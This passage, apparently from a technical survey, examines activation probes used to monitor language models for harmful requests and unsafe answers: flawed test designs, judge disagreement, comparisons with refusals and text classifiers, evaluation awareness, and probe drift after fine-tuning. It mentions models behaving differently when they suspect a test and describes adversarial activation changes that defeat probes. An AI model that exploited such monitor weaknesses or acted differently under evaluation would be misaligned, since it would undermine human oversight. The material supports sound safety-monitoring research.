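| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
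| Gemma-3-12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

On Llama, length alone almost determines the label. Good performance on this data would therefore be weak evidence that the probe reads anything else, although the correlation does not prove that it reads length. A stricter test is to predict the probe's score from length, subtract the prediction, and check whether the remainder still separates the labels.

The first scenario had a subtler flaw, which was that the item numbers in its test-style prompts correlated with the labels. If harmful requests come first in a file, for instance, a low number is a sign of harm. One of the eleven checks tests for shortcuts by rewording prompts with synonyms, and it passes if AUROC falls by less than 0.15. AUROC fell by 0.007, but the rewording had left the item numbers in place, so the check could not detect that shortcut.

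The same requests also appeared in the training and test sets, because the team had split the data by row and many rows repeated a request. A probe could do well by memorizing how the model responds to a particular request. An earlier bug made the software that loaded the training pairs return placeholder text, and a probe could reach a perfect AUROC by detecting that text.

### Labels from an unreliable judge

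Researchers usually rely on other language models to label thousands of answers as safe or unsafe. To check whether such judges agree, Li and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of items on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "unsafe". If two judges each call 1% of answers unsafe, they agree on about 98% of items by chance, so raw agreement would be misleading.

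In the sycophancy scenario, two chat models with 70 and 72 billion parameters agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.80), but Llama Guard 3 agreed with them much less (κ = 0.24 and 0.28). A probe's measured accuracy could therefore change because the developer switched judges, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. In the first scenario, all three judges agreed perfectly on the 200 answers checked, but judges can share errors. Li and colleagues withdrew an earlier set of agreement figures because they could not recover the human labels behind them.

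### The eleven checks

Eight of the checks test prediction, one tests robustness, and two test whether the probe's direction plays a causal role. Li and colleagues chose the cut-offs themselves. The table gives the results for the original experiment.

| Purpose | What the check requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Training examples show the intended property | Partial: 4 of 22 data tests failed |
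| Prediction | The best layer lies in the middle or later part of the model | Pass |
| Prediction | Rewording lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass |
| Prediction | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Pass |
| Prediction | Matching the lengths of the texts changes AUROC by at most 5 points | Partial |
| Prediction | AUROC is at least 0.70 on natural conversations | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested |
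| Prediction | The probe beats a classifier on the model's initial token vectors by at least 10 points | Pass |
| Prediction | A probe retrained on shuffled labels has an AUROC within 0.05 of chance | Pass |
| Robustness | None: the team reports how far AUROC falls when an attacker alters the activations | No threshold |
| Cause | Three ways of measuring the direction's effect agree | Fail |
| Cause | Removing the direction leaves the model's other abilities intact | Partial: Llama passed, Qwen3 failed |

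Shuffling the labels guards against overfitting. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, a probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 training examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were random. The researchers therefore repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, and required the probe's held-out accuracy with the real labels to beat its accuracy with the shuffled ones.

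In the robustness tests, the team made small changes to the activations, chosen to reverse the probe's classifications, and AUROC fell to 0.002 or less in all ten tests. This is less alarming than it looks because the probe was already failing in six of the tests, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.43 before the attack. The attack also requires direct access to the activations, which a user typing a prompt does not have.

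The failed causal check is also weak evidence, because a direction with a large causal effect can fail it. Steering and a related linear method ranked prompts fairly similarly by how much the direction affected them, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.80, but a third method, attribution patching, agreed with neither. In a separate control on Llama and Gemma, the methods disagreed even though interventions changed refusal rates by 71 and 46 percentage points.

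### The repaired test

In the repaired experiment, Li and colleagues kept the requests from the first scenario but gave every test-style prompt the same item number. They grouped each model's 1,000 prompts by identical content, which produced 700 groups, and never split a group between training and testing. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labelled it unsafe. A new linear probe used the activation at the prompt's last token, from a layer fixed in advance, to predict whether the answer would be unsafe.

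| Model | Unsafe answers | AUROC, all prompts (95% interval) | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

The last column is the strongest evidence in the study that a probe can predict behaviour, because a detector that only recognized harmful requests would score 0.5 there. The probe may still use the topic, since a model can be more willing to help with some kinds of harm than others. A classifier that uses only the prompt's words would be a useful comparison, but Li and colleagues report one only for recognizing harmful requests. On 800 prompts from the separate Aegis dataset, that classifier had an AUROC of 0.607, and the probes had 0.873 to 0.886. The repaired test therefore shows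 that activations can predict unsafe answers, but not how much of that prediction could be made without them. No false-positive rate is given for the test, and three of the four models produced 42 to 52 unsafe answers each, so estimates at a strict threshold would be rough.

### The model's own refusals as a comparator

A model that refuses a request has already handled it safely, so its refusals can be counted as alarms and compared with a monitor's. This baseline requires no extra detector. Mishra and colleagues used it in their test on reworded requests, setting every monitor to the same false-positive rate as the refusals. Latent Guard beat the refusals at the template token but not at the instruction token.

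A monitor gains over the refusals by flagging harmful requests that the model answered, and loses by missing ones that the model refused. If r is the share of harmful requests refused, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares that the monitor flags among refused and answered requests,

gain = (1 − r) × h₂ − r × (1 − h₁)

For Latent Guard at the template token, typical values are r = 0.32, h₁ = 0.94 and h₂ = 0.18, so the gain is 0.12 − 0.02, or about 10 percentage points. The median of the individual models' gains is 7 points. The whole gain comes from requests labelled as answered, so it matters that many of those "answers" were partial, sanitized or unrecognized refusals.

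Mishra and colleagues also varied the number of training labels to test what the template-token probes detect. A linear probe did 8 points better than the model's refusals when trained on 100 examples per class, but 2.5 points worse when trained on 2,000. If the probe detected harm, more labels for harm should have improved it. Across 38 combinations of probe, token and training set, every monitor that clearly caught more than the refusals did also tracked the model's decisions.

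The study included text classifiers trained on the same examples as the probes. One used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. Others used sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate small model produces to summarize a text.

| Trained on 2,000 examples per class | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, instruction token | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe, instruction token | 0.809 | 36.0% |
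| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |

On ordinary held-out prompts, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 and even a TF-IDF classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98, so that test could hardly distinguish them. On the reworded prompts, the probes did better than classifiers using word counts but no better overall than those using sentence embeddings. On harmful requests framed persuasively, however, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's.

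Other studies find that probes have a larger advantage over text-only classifiers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The probes' lead shrank to 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts on OR-Bench. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that probes trained to find a safety classifier's mistakes caught 29 to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset. A classifier based on words and character sequences caught 7 to 56%, and was at least 21 points worse than the probes in every case.

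How well text baselines perform also depends on the dataset. Lee and Kondor found that TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks when the same telltale words appear in both the training and test data, and much worse when the researchers keep those words out of the training data.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A probe that is worse than a text monitor can still be worth running if it catches different cases. Suppose a text monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful requests and a probe catches 40. The probe doesn't help if the monitor already catches all 40. But if the monitor misses 30 of them, the two together catch 90, although they also raise more false alarms.

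In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) proposed comparing the performance of a deception monitor that has access to a probe's scores with that of one that sees only text. The difference is the boost. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts the resulting evidence as favourable to probes but describes direct comparisons as mixed overall. In one comparison, an AI agent that audits other models for misalignment did no better with access to internal states.

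For harmful requests, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tests the same question with four text guards and three monitors that read activations. It uses 344 requests that Gemma-4-31B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the best text guard missed 153 of the 344 requests, and the two probes missed 259 and 270. The best pair of monitors missed 108, but their combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the best guard alone missed 116. When each pair's total false-positive rate was limited to 1%, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it never beat the best guard alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one of the 21 pairs.

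In theory, gains on such tasks should be small. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information than the text about a question that the text settles. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this for monitors that try to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. An ideal text monitor would match a probe, but a probe can still do better in practice because real text monitors miss things.

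A probe can help more when the question is how the model reached its answer. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and tested whether a monitor could tell that the hint had caused the answer. The text alone doesn't show this, so the labels came from rerunning each model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations. The same may be true of deception when the transcript contains no trace of what the model knows or intends.

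### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The results differ partly because the studies define success differently.

| Study | Target | Comparator | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, repaired test | Unsafe answer | Chance | AUROC |
| Mishra and colleagues | Harmful request | The model's refusals and text classifiers | Requests caught at the refusals' false-positive rate |
| Parrack and colleagues | Deception | The same kind of monitor without a probe | Improvement from adding the probe |

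The domestic-violence request shows that whether a score counts as correct depends on what the probe is meant to predict. The unsafe-answer probe's score of 0.069 correctly predicts a refusal, so it counts as a success for Li and colleagues. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, the same low score would count as a missed harmful request. A behaviour probe is meant to follow the model's decision closely, but a harmfulness monitor that does so is less useful as an independent check.

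The choice of comparator matters too. An AUROC of 0.983 is far above chance, but Mishra and colleagues would also require the probe to catch something the model's refusals do not. A probe that predicts refusals perfectly can save the compute needed to generate an answer, but it adds no protection if the model was going to refuse anyway.

The choice of harmless prompts for setting the threshold can reverse a result within one study. Mishra and colleagues used both everyday requests with an alarming word added and harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text. When they set the false-positive rate on the alarming-word requests alone, a linear probe at the instruction token caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the models' refusals did. At that threshold, however, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4%. When they set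 the rate on the jailbreak-style prompts alone, the probe caught 8 points fewer harmful requests than the refusals did. AUROC on the pooled data does not show this trade-off because it combines both kinds of false alarm.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in a safety evaluation than in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it suspects a test could make it suspect one, so researchers have looked for signs of suspicion in its activations instead.

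Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted difference-of-means probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they selected separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. They checked for simple shortcuts and found that prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. The probe also classified 94% of prompts from a sandbagging evaluation and all of those from an insider-trading evaluation as tests, which suggested that safety evaluations look artificial to the model.

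These baselines rule out length and punctuation as complete explanations, but not the overall layout of a benchmark question. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe sometimes classified ordinary users' maths questions as tests, and that prompts it classified as tests often had more structure.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's layout from its purpose in tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while real users write freely. Devbunova therefore rewrote some users' questions as benchmark items and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as free-form test prompts. The main training sets had 1,076 prompts each and matching length distributions. The table shows how often two probes at layer 24 classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

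| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and chats | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' questions, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' questions rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training data produced a probe that followed layout in all four rows. Rewriting users' questions in a formal academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect. The rewriting model had mistakenly added answers to some questions. Removing those answers made the probe more likely to classify the questions as evaluations, so the answers had not caused the effect.

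The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize each source. The probe classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, even though such a line need not contain any sign that someone is running a test. It may have recognized the style of the dialogue dataset, or of the model that rewrote the users' questions. A better test would use prompts from sources left out of training.

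The first probe's failure does not directly refute Nguyen and colleagues either, since they used a larger model and different training contrasts. The two studies' results on safety prompts also differ. Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. Most of these prompts are short, direct harmful requests, whereas the evaluations that Nguyen and colleagues tested included elaborate fictional scenarios.

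Training on both layouts is still a sensible precaution, and a similar method works for guard models. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a guard fine-tuned on harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording caught 98% of the indirect requests that the model would answer. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because its training data used such wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

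*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains a newer probe on 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in the wording that indicates a test or ordinary use. Layout therefore doesn't separate the two classes in training, although the probe could still learn words such as "benchmark". The test data include real conversations from WildChat and maths problems from GSM8K, which differ in layout as well as purpose, so a high score on those two sets would not show whether the probe detects evaluation awareness or responds to format.

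## What safety fine-tuning does to a frozen probe's accuracy

Most results so far come from probes applied to the model they were fitted on. A developer who later trains that model to refuse more requests needs to know whether the old probe still works.

### The frozen-probe test

The basic test has five steps:

1. Fit a probe to the original model's activations at a chosen layer and token, and record its AUROC on held-out prompts.
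2. Change the model.
3. Run the same held-out prompts through the changed model and store the activations at the same layer and token.
4. Score them with the old weights and constant. If the developer rescaled the activations before fitting, the old means and variances stay in use too.
5. Fit a new probe to the changed model and test it on the same held-out prompts.

Step 4 measures the damage, and step 5 measures how much of it a new probe can undo:

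share recovered = (refitted AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen AUROC)

Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and a refitted probe reaches 0.94. Refitting recovers 0.14 of the lost 0.15, or 93%. A share near 100% indicates representational drift, in which the new activations still separate the two classes but the old probe weights no longer distinguish them. A share near 0% means that no linear probe can recover the difference between the classes from the new activations, at least with the available labels.

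### Quantization does little damage, fine-tuning a lot

Duan ran the test on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for four targets:

- harmful requests, from WildGuardMix
- personal data, such as names and addresses, in the prompt
- high-stakes situations, described with synthetic templates
- "refusal-compliance", which contrasts the unsafe prompts in XSTest with harmless ones that sound unsafe

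Each dataset had up to 1,000 prompts, and Duan used 70% of them for training. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each of the five was fitted on a different subsample of the training data.

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, refusals and removing personal data), the same three adapters merged into the model's weights, and a QLoRA adapter for refusals. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model. The design has 2,880 combinations of model, target, update, layer and subsample, called cells, but three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

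| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the loss in accuracy comes from the change in weights, not from how the developer serves the model. Duan describes QLoRA as the most damaging update, but the training data in that comparison also differed. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on refusals, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training data, and probes for harmful requests lost accuracy mainly after safety training.

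The 1,680 fine-tuning cells also make the evidence look broader than it is, because they all come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and the merged versions are near-duplicates. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40 to 47%, is too narrow because it treats every cell as an independent test. As a partial check, Duan trained the refusal adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

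The probe's target mattered as much as the kind of update. The last column of the next table is calculated from Duan's counts. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, and none of the drops for high-stakes situations, so nearly all of each target's drops must have come from its 420 fine-tuning cells.

| Target | Original AUROC (median) | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
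|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan suggests that fine-tuning can displace the presence of personal data more easily than harmfulness because it is a narrow, surface-level property, while harmfulness is broad. The models with the LoRA adapter for removing personal data, whether merged or separate, were also trained directly on text containing such data. The probes for personal data were already the weakest before fine-tuning.

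High-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUROC but 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figures are rough because, with about 150 harmless test prompts, that rate allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual prompt can change the result considerably.

A frozen probe can keep nearly all of its AUROC after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim tested harmful-prompt probes on 16 public model updates, including several that turned a base model into a chat model, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Alarm thresholds were less stable. Shire and Kim had chosen the layer and regularization strength on the original model, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers, including some that a developer would probably not choose.

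The layer also mattered in *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), which tested probes that detect requests for private information an AI agent should not share with the person asking. Das and Fioretto fitted the probes on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its instruction-trained version. Accuracy fell in most layers but held in several later ones. They recommend retraining the probes after any fine-tuning, since fitting a linear probe takes so little compute.

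### Why the loss looks like drift

To find out whether fine-tuning had destroyed the information, Duan refitted probes in 42 cells. The median share recovered was 98%.

In the toy case where an update swapped the two numbers in every activation, all the information survived, so refitting the probe restored its score. An update that set the informative number to 5 for every prompt would instead erase the information. Harmful and harmless activations would no longer differ in that number, and refitting could not help.

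Refitting alone is not conclusive, because a new probe learns from labels and may find a different cue from the one the old probe used. Duan's repair method avoids this problem. It leaves the probe as it is and translates the new activations into the old coordinates:

score = h(Aφ(x))

Here φ(x) is the changed model's activation for prompt x, A is a matrix, and h is the frozen probe. To find A, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and looks for the matrix that brings each new activation closest to its old counterpart. One way is to minimize

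Σᵢ ‖Aφ(xᵢ) − φ_old(xᵢ)‖²

For the swapped numbers, A is the matrix that swaps them back. It turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which the frozen probe again scores as 2. For activations of 4,096 numbers, A has nearly 17 million entries, so the fit needs some restriction. Shire and Kim tried two restrictions, one that penalizes large entries and one that allows only rotations and reflections.

A realigned linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations, because

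w·(Aφ(x)) + b = (Aᵀw)·φ(x) + b

The repaired probe's weights, Aᵀw, come from the old weights and the unlabelled pairs, so the repair cannot learn a new shortcut from labels. If the repair restores AUROC, the distinction the old probe used must still be present in linear form.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells, 54 for each target. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, which included 51 cells for personal data and 9 for refusal-compliance. The criterion was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count at 0.71. But the actual results were much better. Probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Probes for harmful requests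 returned to at least 0.954, slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations, and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes worse.

To realign a probe, the developer needs the old model or its stored activations to make the pairs. Shire and Kim found that realignment repairs the ranking of cases but does not necessarily restore the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

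*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same kind of drift when a model's training was continued. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, and an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) fitted to unlabelled pairs restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched or sheared.

In one experiment, Dingeto also erased information from a model's activations by training the model to move them closer to a reconstruction made from a text description of them. Details missing from the reconstruction disappeared from the activations. Refitted probes lost accuracy too, although the model predicted text as well as before. Normal language performance therefore doesn't guarantee that the activations still contain the property a probe relies on.

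After ordinary training, refitting a probe can recover only part of its lost accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe's accuracy through reinforcement learning on code. The probe identified which of several tasks in the prompt belonged to a named item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting raised it to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The probe did not target a safety property, but the result suggests that Duan's 98% may not apply to long reinforcement learning, since Duan's updates were all quantization or small adapters.

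The evidence suggests that probe directions change substantially during supervised fine-tuning and only slightly in the later stages of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares probe directions fitted separately at each stage of OLMo-3. The directions fitted after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B model) and 0.83 (32B model) with the base model's direction. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 study that Shire and Kim summarize, applied frozen probes to the stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment closed much of it but sometimes did worse than leaving the probe alone, so it does not always work as it did in Duan's experiments. Frozen probes can also lose accuracy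 while refitted probes improve, as the refitted ones did after OLMo-3's post-training in Wu and Wei's experiments.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with many probes may not have time to retest all of them after each update. Duan therefore trained models to predict the change in a probe's AUROC before anyone tests it on the updated model. The inputs included the target, layer and kind of update, the probe's original accuracy, and measures such as the distance between the two classes' average activations. The baselines used the average change for similar cells.

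The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the two rank in the same order and 0 means no relationship. For each row, Duan left out part of the data during training and tested the predictions on that part.

| Left out | Best lookup | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One target | 0.62 | 0.67 |
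| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

When a developer can retest only 30% of the cells, retesting those with the highest predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops than other ways of choosing them.

The first two rows probably overstate how well the method handles a new kind of update. When Duan left out a LoRA adapter, its merged copy stayed in the training data, and the two damage almost exactly the same probes. The trained predictor could match them by their purpose, which a lookup based on the update's name could not do. The last row is closest to the situation of a developer with a new model, and there the gain was smallest and fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set for success. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

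### Probes that measure angles to examples

Another approach is to give the probe inputs that change less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose a set of example prompts a₁, …, a_k, called anchors, and described each activation by its angles to theirs:

r(x) = [∠(φ(x), φ(a₁)), …, ∠(φ(x), φ(a_k))]

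where ∠(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). The probe then reads these k angles in place of the activation itself. A local anchored probe uses one layer. A global one joins the activations of several layers into a single long vector before measuring the angles. Since the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, the same probe can also run on a different model with larger or smaller activations.

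Rotating or reflecting a whole space does not change the angles between its vectors. For example, the activation (3, 1) and an anchor at (2, 0) are 18.4° apart. After their coordinates are swapped, they are at (1, 3) and (0, 2), still 18.4° apart. But the developer has to run the anchor through the new model to get this benefit, because the new activation is 71.6° away from the old anchor.

Bakker and Louizos fitted probes on XSTest for two sizes of Qwen2.5, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals with LoRA or QLoRA. The table shows the lowest and highest average drop in AUROC across those four updates, in points out of 100.

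| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
| Local anchored, old anchor activations | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Local anchored, new anchor activations | 2.6–7.6 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Global anchored, old anchor activations | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Global anchored, new anchor activations | 3.2–6.5 | 0.2–1.5 |

Global anchored probes lost the least accuracy on both models, but the anchors may not be the main reason. A global probe also uses six layers at once, while the standard and local figures are averages over single-layer probes. The local probes therefore isolate the effect of the anchors better. With the old anchor activations, they did better than standard probes on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. The experiment does not include a standard probe that uses all six layers together, which would be a fairer comparison for the global probes.

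Running the anchors through the updated model roughly halved the local probes' losses on the 7B model, but it made little difference to the global probes' losses or increased them. If refusal training had simply rotated the activations, recomputing the anchor activations should have removed the loss. The result fits Dingeto's finding that rotation accounts for only part of the drift. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, the global probes' losses on the 3B model rose to between 6.3 and 7.7 points.

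These results also qualify Duan's finding about refusal-compliance. Both studies used this target and the same larger model, but standard probes lost 5 to 8 points on average here, while Duan's median losses for this target after fine-tuning were at most 1 point. The studies used different refusal examples, and averages are more affected than medians by a few badly damaged layers. Probes for a target that stay accurate after one round of refusal training may therefore lose accuracy after another.

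### Most labels describe the prompt

None of the main results in these studies shows that an old probe still predicts what the updated model will do. All four of Duan's targets are properties of the prompt. Even "refusal-compliance" only separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones, so its labels stay the same however the model responds. The XSTest labels used by Bakker and Louizos don't depend on the response either. Das and Fioretto label a request by whether it seeks private information, even if the agent would never have revealed any.

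To test a frozen probe that predicts the model's answers, the developer must rerun the prompts on the updated model and label the new answers. If refusal training turns an unsafe answer into a refusal, the correct label for that prompt changes from positive to negative. A probe that correctly flagged the prompt before training and still gives it the same score is now wrong.

Duan made one small check on responses, across 12 cells. Probes applied to the response lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes applied to the prompt. This is too little data to establish a general difference, but the gap is a reason not to assume that response probes are as stable as prompt probes.

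A prompt probe can also keep working while the model's behaviour changes, as Cao and colleagues found when ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, another anonymous 2026 study that Shire and Kim summarize, reaches a similar conclusion for compressed models. An unchanged AUROC for a harmful-request probe therefore does not show that the model still refuses.

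This can happen when training changes how a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether German texts were written by humans or AI, linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers worse at telling the two apart. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect this, and post-training corrected them. In both tasks, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model's answers were correct.

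Laubrock also found that probes fitted on the base model transferred well on the tokens of the text, but less well at the position where the model produces its answer. Cao and colleagues saw a similar difference between the end of the request and the last marker token before the answer. Developers may therefore face a trade-off, because a frozen probe seems most stable on the tokens that reveal least about the model's decision.

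### Safer models make unsafe answers rarer

Safety training also affects a probe's precision by making unsafe answers less common, even if the probe's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often versions of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the final instruction-trained model. Suppose that a probe for unsafe answers catches 80% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% on both models. If π is the share of answers that are unsafe,

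precision = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.01(1 − π))

For the base model this gives 0.312 / (0.312 + 0.0061), or 98%. For the final model it gives 0.0312 / (0.0312 + 0.0096), or 76%. In 10,000 requests, the numbers are:

| | Base model | Final instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 3,900 | 390 |
| Caught | 3,120 | 312 |
| Missed | 780 | 78 |
| False alarms | 61 | 96 |
| Precision | 98% | 76% |

A tenth as many unsafe answers now get past the probe, so the fall in precision does not mean that the system has become less safe. But about one in four of the alarms a reviewer reads is now false, up from one in fifty.

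The change is larger in ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 resembles those in SORRY-Bench and the rest never lead to unsafe answers, the same probe's precision falls from 24% to 3%.

The rate of unsafe answers can rise or fall from one stage of training to the next. In Latif and colleagues' tests, it was already 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which would give a precision of 71%. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it by a smaller amount. The version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering ended at 7.6%, which would give a precision of 87%. A probe's precision would therefore rise and fall across these versions even if the probe stayed the same.

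Assuming that the true-positive and false-positive rates stay fixed is probably optimistic. Safety training is likely to remove the most obvious unsafe answers first, and those that remain may be harder to detect. The false-positive rate could also rise, because a probe that partly detects harmful requests, rather than unsafe answers, will keep flagging the many requests that the model used to answer unsafely and now refuses. At the extreme, a probe that flags every harmful request has a precision on SORRY-Bench equal to the share of unsafe answers, so its precision would fall from 39% to 3.9%.

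Rare unsafe answers also make the probe harder to test. A set of 450 harmful requests would produce about 176 unsafe answers from the base OLMo 3 model but only about 18 from the final one, so a developer would need about ten times as many prompts to collect the same number from the final model. If the probe caught 14 of those 18, its true recall could plausibly be from 55% to 91%. Bakker and Louizos had this problem when they moved probes for unsafe answers to newer models, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.0 to 4.8% of the prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. At those rates, 200 prompts would produce only 2 to 10 unsafe answers. For one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC was 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, which is compatible with both a useless probe and a fairly good one.

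## What model updates do to a probe's alarm threshold

The precision figures for OLMo 3 are based on the assumption that a probe's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same after safety training. An update can change both rates even if the probe ranks prompts as well as before.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate sets the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of the curve lies above that point. Scores for harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and the same spread, so the probe catches 75% of them.

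When an update moves the activations by d on average, the average score of a linear probe with weights w moves by w·d. If harmful and harmless activations move in the same way, all their scores shift together. An update can also stretch the scores, which moves the highest ones furthest.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
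| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Multiply by 1.1, then add 0.5 | 4.8% | 91% | 0.98 |
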